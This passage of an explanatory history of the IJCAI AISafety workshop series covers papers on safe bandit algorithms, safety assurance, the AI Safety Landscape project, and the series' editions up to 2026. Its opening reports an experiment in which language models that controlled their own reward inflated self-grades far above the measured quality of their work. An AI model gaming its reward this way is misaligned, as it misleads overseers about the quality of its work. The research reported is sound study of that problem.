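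When Llama's own grades set its reward in the summarising task, the reward rose to about 0.95, while the measured quality of its summaries was about 0.05. Quality was about 0.20 with an outside reward and no self-grading. Self-grades exceeded quality by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by 0.55 when they did not. The 0.55 figure may overstate the model's overconfidence, because Africa and Ting measured quality by overlap with a reference summary, and a good summary can use different words. But that problem affects both conditions, so it does not explain the difference between them. Inflation was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20, and Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

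The experimenters had given these models control of their reward, so the models did not have to gain access to their own memory. The experiment shows that ordinary training can teach a model to exploit such control, which the AIXI simulations could not show. It does not show whether a model would seek that control on its own.

### What counts as a good treatment?

The safe learning session's paper on clinical trials concerned a different fault in a reward, which is that the average may be the wrong thing to maximise. Aboutalebi, Precup and Schuster (2019), in *Learning Modular Safe Policies in the Bandit Setting*, studied the multi-armed bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs and learns from each result. In a clinical trial, the options are treatments and the payoffs are patients' outcomes. An algorithm could assign more patients to the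 better treatment as results come in, instead of dividing them equally until the end.

Most bandit algorithms minimise regret, the total difference between the best option's average payoff and the average payoffs of the options chosen. Aboutalebi and colleagues objected that a few exceptional patients can raise a treatment's average even if the treatment fails many others. They let doctors supply their own scoring rule, such as the average minus a multiple of the variance, and defined regret by that score. The rule must satisfy the mild condition that changing one patient's result moves the estimated score by no more than a constant divided by the number of patients.

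Their algorithm, BESA+, modifies an earlier one called BESA. To compare two treatments fairly when one has more results than the other, BESA draws a random sample from the larger set to match the size of the smaller, then chooses the treatment whose sample has the higher average. But BESA can keep choosing the worse treatment. Suppose treatment A always scores 0.4, while B scores anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability and so averages 0.5. If B's first patient scores below 0.4, which happens 40% of the time, BESA compares that result with a single result from A and chooses A. B then gets no more patients, so the same comparison repeats for ever.

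BESA+ prevents this by requiring at least log(*t*) trials of each treatment by round *t*, or about seven by round 1,000. Aboutalebi and colleagues proved that BESA+'s total regret then grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds, the best rate possible for this kind of problem. In 200 simulated runs of examples like the one above, BESA's regret grew almost in a straight line, while BESA+ learned to choose the better option.

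They also used the survival times of lung cancer patients who had received one of two treatments. Whenever an algorithm chose a treatment, the program picked a past patient who had received it and used that patient's survival time as the payoff. The second treatment had the higher average survival time because of a few long survivors, but more of its patients died early. When the score was the average minus the variance, the first treatment was better, and BESA+ had less regret than the five other algorithms. But three of those (BESA, UCB1 and Thompson sampling) maximise the average, so they were bound to do badly by this measure. The fairer comparison is with the other two, MV-LCB and ExpExp, which take variance into account.

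The choice of score is also odd for a medical trial, because variance penalizes unexpectedly long survival as much as early death. Aboutalebi and colleagues had raised this objection to earlier work. Their method could have used a score based only on the worst outcomes, and they tested one on simulated data but did not report it for the cancer patients.

"Safe" here means that the algorithm looks for a treatment with consistent results, not that it keeps patients safe while it learns. To learn, it must keep trying the worse treatment. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2019), which appeared three months after the workshop, addresses that problem by requiring the expected payoff to stay above a set threshold at every stage, with high probability. It also repeats a remark from 2015 that nobody had yet used a bandit algorithm in a clinical trial, despite decades of papers that gave trials as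 the motivating example.

### The invited paper and the engineers' view

John McDermid, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York wrote the invited paper, *Towards a Framework for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*. Engineers use "assurance" to mean showing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

In their call, the organisers had described the foundations of traditional safety engineering as "inadequate" for learning systems that act in the physical world. The York researchers McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues later took a milder position in *The Safety of Autonomy*. They wrote that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes", but that engineers must supplement them, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions. Which position fits better depends largely on the system. An engineer can add new checks to the established process for a self-driving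 car, but an agent that might rewrite its own reward function would undermine the evidence that the process relies on.

McDermid and Habli later helped turn this approach into practical guidance. Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues (2022) published *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, and York released a new version by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) in July 2026. Rob Alexander, a new author on that version, had helped organise WAISE.

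### The AI Safety Landscape

The AI Safety Landscape, an attempt to agree on the field's scope and main categories, began on the second day in Macao. The organisers planned short talks by invited speakers on each part of the proposed landscape, followed by panels. The University of York's announcement, *AI Safety 2019*, listed McDermid as one of that day's speakers.

The organisers wanted a common vocabulary, because people who design trains and people who study hypothetical superintelligence use words such as "safety" and "risk" differently. SafeAI's *AI Safety Landscape* explains that they hoped to publish a series of reports on the field's needs, practices and gaps, and perhaps eventually a formal "body of knowledge" like those of other engineering disciplines. Others had already begun similar work. The Future of Life Institute had a map of AI safety research, York was preparing a body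 of knowledge on autonomous systems, and DeepMind divided the field into specification, robustness and assurance.

The group met again on 6 February 2020 at Bloomberg's offices in New York. By then it had a draft set of categories, but the participants disagreed with much of it. They pointed out that policy and governance were missing. Some suggested making ethics its own category and dividing "Foundations" into theory on one side and context and risk assessment on the other. They also discussed whether monitoring a running system belonged under architecture, and whether to build on an existing classification or start again.

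They also debated whether to include AGI. The argument for including it was that several of its problems, such as value alignment and explainability, already had counterparts in present systems. The argument against was that AGI was still hypothetical and some of its dangers would not appear until much more powerful systems existed, so covering them might be of little immediate use to engineers and regulators. Leaving AGI out would have made the map easier to finish, but would also have removed one side of the connection the organisers had set out to make.

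The participants wanted an interactive online guide that would show different material to researchers, engineers, regulators and the public. People from more than a dozen organisations offered to contribute. The group planned to release a specification within a couple of months, with revised categories and rules for running the project. They also planned to meet again at IJCAI in Japan later that year.

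The project seems to have faded before it produced the guide. The AISafety organisers still invited position papers on the Landscape in their 2020 call for papers on EasyChair. *AI Safety Landscape* (Hernández-Orallo, 2020) is a two-page paper on the project in the proceedings of a workshop held with a conference on dependable computer systems in Valencia that summer. There is no sign of the planned specification or of a completed body of knowledge.

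## How did the series continue after 2019?

AISafety had five more editions after Macao. The latest on record was held in Jeju, South Korea, in August 2024, and IJCAI's workshop lists for 2025 and 2026 do not include the series. The organisers hardly changed their questions across these editions, but over time fewer papers were about the goals of AI systems and more were about whether their components work reliably.

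### The editions from 2020 to 2024

According to EasyChair's *AISafety 2020*, the second edition was originally going to meet in Yokohama, Japan, on 11 and 12 July 2020. IJCAI postponed its conference to January 2021 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the workshop took place online. Espinoza, McDermid and colleagues (2020) edited the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2020*, which CEUR-WS published on 16 July 2020, about six months before the workshop.

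Because of the delay, two editions took place in 2021. The third met online that August. The fourth was held in Vienna in July 2022 and was the first AISafety workshop at a joint IJCAI-ECAI conference.

In 2023 the series returned to Macao and merged with Safe RL, a workshop on safe reinforcement learning. Safe RL's *AI Safety* explains that the organisers expected a joint programme to be "more compelling". The two workshops shared a schedule but kept separate committees, deadlines and selection. The same page calls AISafety "a good IJCAI tradition since 2019", so another group of organisers gave the same starting date, though they may have taken it from their new partners.

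The 2024 edition lasted one day, 4 August. It received 11 submissions and accepted 8 papers, according to the preface by Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2024) in *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)*.

| Edition | Place | Date | CEUR-WS volume | Session papers | Posters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Macao | 11–12 August 2019 | 2419 | 13, plus 1 invited | 7 |
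| 2020 | Online (planned for Yokohama) | January 2021 | 2640 | 11 | 5 |
| 2021 | Online | 19–20 August 2021 | 2916 | 11 | 7 |
| 2022 | Vienna | 24–25 July 2022 | 3215 | – | – |
| 2023 | Macao, with Safe RL | 21–22 August 2023 | 3505 | 9 | None |
| 2024 | Jeju | 4 August 2024 | – | 8 | None |

A dash marks a missing figure. CEUR-WS also published the papers from Jeju, but dblp's series page ends with 2023. The page can therefore miss an edition that had proceedings, so its lack of a 2018 entry is weaker evidence. The organisers' own numbering does not have this problem.

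### Did the workshop shrink?

The total number of papers fell from 21 in 2019 to 8 in 2024, but much of that drop is due to the absence of posters from the last two programmes. Session papers fell fairly gradually over the same period, from 13 to 8.

Even these figures are not quite comparable. The joint 2023 volume may contain only some of the papers presented, because publication in it was optional for Safe RL authors. dblp's *AISafety/SafeRL@IJCAI 2023* lists just one paper in the session on safe reinforcement learning. AISafety authors could also keep accepted papers out of the proceedings, according to EasyChair's *AISafety 2023*. The 2024 call had the same rule, but it does not affect the figure of 8, which counts acceptances.

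Travel may also have reduced the numbers. The second and third editions were online, but the organisers held the 2023 and 2024 workshops entirely in person because they thought a hybrid event would take too much work. With rare exceptions, an author who could not go to Macao or Jeju could not present a paper.

SafeAI, which many of the same people organised, did not shrink. Its second edition was held in New York on 7 February 2020, the day after the Landscape group's meeting there. The next two were online, in February 2021 and February 2022, and the fifth was in Washington on 13 and 14 February 2023. It had 45 submissions in 2020. Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021), in *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)*, reported 44 submissions for the third edition, of which they accepted 13 as full papers, 11 as posters and one as a talk. Pedroza, Huang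 and colleagues (2023), in *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)*, reported 48 for the fifth, of which they accepted 17 as full papers and 11 as posters.

So in early 2023 the organisers could still attract plenty of authors with nearly the same questions. A general loss of interest in AI safety is unlikely to explain why AISafety published such a small volume later that year. The location, the timing and the choice of conference are more plausible explanations, but the figures are not enough to tell which of them mattered. SafeAI was also more selective, accepting 35% of its submissions as full papers in 2023, while AISafety accepted 72% in 2024.

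### The questions and the people

The organisers posed ten questions each year from 2019 to 2021. They left out the one about "bounded morality" in 2022 and 2023, then restored it in 2024 and added an eleventh: "How to safeguard GenAI/LLMs/ML?" GenAI is generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, and LLMs are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots.

The 2023 call does not mention language models, although ChatGPT had made them famous in November 2022, about six months before the workshop's deadline. EasyChair's *AISafety 2024* mentions them in its introduction, where the organisers warned that such systems "may compromise human values with harmful or untruthful responses". But they did not add language models to their list of topics. That list grew from 18 entries to 21, and the new ones were the detection and mitigation of safety risks, systems in which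 humans and machines share control, and ways to comply with recent AI regulations. Corrigibility, reward hacking and the safety of AGI stayed on the list throughout.

The organisers changed gradually. Han Yu and Freddy Lécué left after the first edition, and McDermid and Castillo-Effen replaced them. Gabriel Pedroza of CEA LIST joined for 2021 and was listed first among the organisers from 2022. By 2024 the series had an organising committee of four (Pedroza, Huang, Chen and Fabio Arnez of CEA LIST) and a steering committee of six. Five of the eight organisers of the 2019 Macao workshop were still on one of these committees.

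Ó hÉigeartaigh was not among the organisers after 2021, so the Cambridge centre no longer had anyone on the committee. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute stayed, so the series still had an organiser from a group concerned with the largest risks. The link with WAISE became more visible, and all four of the 2018 WAISE organisers had a role in AISafety in 2024. Espinoza and Theodorou were on the steering committee, and Alexander and Avila-García were reviewers. Other reviewers came from Audi, BMW, Renault, Intel and Nvidia.

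### From goals to components

Eight of the 13 session papers in Macao were in the sessions on reinforcement learning safety and on value alignment, ethics and bias. dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2020* lists a smaller session on safe and value-aligned learning with three papers, including *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* by Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan. Reward inference means working out what someone wants from the choices they make, and the result depends on which options the system believes the person had. A robot that sees its owner choose tea might conclude that the owner prefers tea to coffee, even though there was no coffee in the house.

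The same programme has a session on the AI Safety Landscape, with a single paper by McDermid and Yan Jia. EasyChair's *AISafety 2021* shows that a year later the organisers no longer invited position papers on the Landscape, which is further evidence that the project was fading.

The 2021 papers covered an unusually wide range of subjects, still including both the concern that advanced AI might be impossible to control and the certification of AI for aviation. dblp lists 18 papers under *AISafety@IJCAI 2021*. Roman Yampolskiy is an author of four of them, including *Uncontrollability of Artificial Intelligence*. A paper in another session, on certification, described work on standards for approving AI in aircraft.

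That range had narrowed by 2023. The session on governance, policy and value alignment had only one paper, and the paper's title uses "alignment" to mean compliance with the European Union's AI Act, not agreement between a machine's goals and human values. In 2024 no session was about values. Pedroza and colleagues wrote that the workshop had a "particular focus" on reinforcement learning that year, but none of the eight paper titles mentions it. The phrase may be left over from the merger with Safe RL.

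The 2024 sessions covered safety assessment, attacks and privacy, generative AI, and resistance to noise and hardware faults. Several papers applied established engineering ideas to neural networks. Qiang Wen and three co-authors wrote about "N-version" machine learning for autonomous vehicles. In N-version design, engineers build several versions of the same component and compare their outputs, so that one faulty version need not cause an accident. If three networks each misread 1% of road signs and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be wrong at most about 0.03% of the time. But if all three fail on the same signs, the vote is still wrong 1% of the time. The benefit therefore depends on how different the versions are, and networks that learn from similar data may well share weaknesses.

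Another paper, *Global Clipper*, dealt with soft errors in object detectors based on transformers, the design that language models also use. Soft errors are temporary faults in a computer's memory or circuits, and cosmic radiation can cause them by flipping a single bit. In the common 32-bit format for numbers, one flipped bit can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>, which can overwhelm the network's other values. One defence is to find the normal range of the network's activations and limit any value outside it. Three of the paper's authors, Syed Qutub, Karthik Pattabiraman and Michael Paulitsch, had also contributed to a 2021 paper on supervising activation ranges in convolutional networks, a common design for processing images.

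Both papers in the generative AI session were about detection. One was about detecting text unlike a language model's training data. This "out-of-distribution" problem had also come up in 2020 and 2023, and the engineers at WAISE had faced a version of it with their test images. The other paper was about how prompts, the instructions users give a language model, affect attempts to recognise AI-generated text. Neither title is about a model pursuing the wrong goal or resisting correction.

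The keynotes had a similar emphasis. Konstantin Dmitriev spoke about aviation rules for machine learning and went through a certification case from start to finish, and Loïc Cantat reported on Confiance.ai, a research programme on trustworthy AI. At SafeAI the year before, Stuart Russell, Mark Nitzberg and Song-Chun Zhu had held a panel on AGI and alignment, so the organisers had not given up those subjects, which had almost disappeared from the AISafety papers. Titles are only a rough guide to what papers contain, and with eight or nine papers a year, two or three different submissions could have changed the balance of topics.

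### IJCAI in 2025 and 2026

IJCAI met in Montreal in August 2025 and held a second event in Guangzhou, China. The Montreal workshop list does not include AISafety or any other workshop with "safety" in its title. An earlier list, numbered W1 to W34, also covers workshops that were eventually held in Guangzhou, and it does not include AISafety either. Only a workshop added late to the Guangzhou programme could be missing from both lists.

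User-Aligned Assessment of Adaptive AI Systems was perhaps the closest workshop in subject. It covered how to evaluate systems that change after people start using them. AAIR Lab (2025) named David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who works on AI safety, among its provisional speakers. Other workshops covered explainable AI, deepfake detection and trust between agents.

The 2026 conference, again a joint IJCAI-ECAI, was in Bremen, Germany, with workshops from 15 to 17 August. IJCAI's list has no AISafety workshop, though it skips one number, WS31, much as the Stockholm list skipped W40. It does have several workshops on safety and closely related subjects:

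- SAFER (one day) set out to write a roadmap for trustworthy "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own.
- RobustifAI (one day) was about making generative AI reliable. RobustifAI's call includes the prevention of misuse and assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.
- The second Workshop on AIGC Safety (half a day) dealt with AI-generated content and the models that produce it.
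- The first IJCAI Workshop on Safe Physical AI (two days) covered machines such as robots, vehicles and medical devices.
- TRUST-AI (two days) was the second European workshop on trustworthy AI.

Safe Physical AI was the closest to AISafety's engineering side. Its call, *1st IJCAI Workshop on Safe Physical AI*, lists verification, monitoring and safe interaction between humans and robots, which all have close counterparts in the AISafety calls. It also includes autonomous weapons among the systems of interest, but its suggested topics do not include AGI or corrigibility. SAFER's plan for a shared roadmap resembles the AI Safety Landscape but covers only one kind of system.
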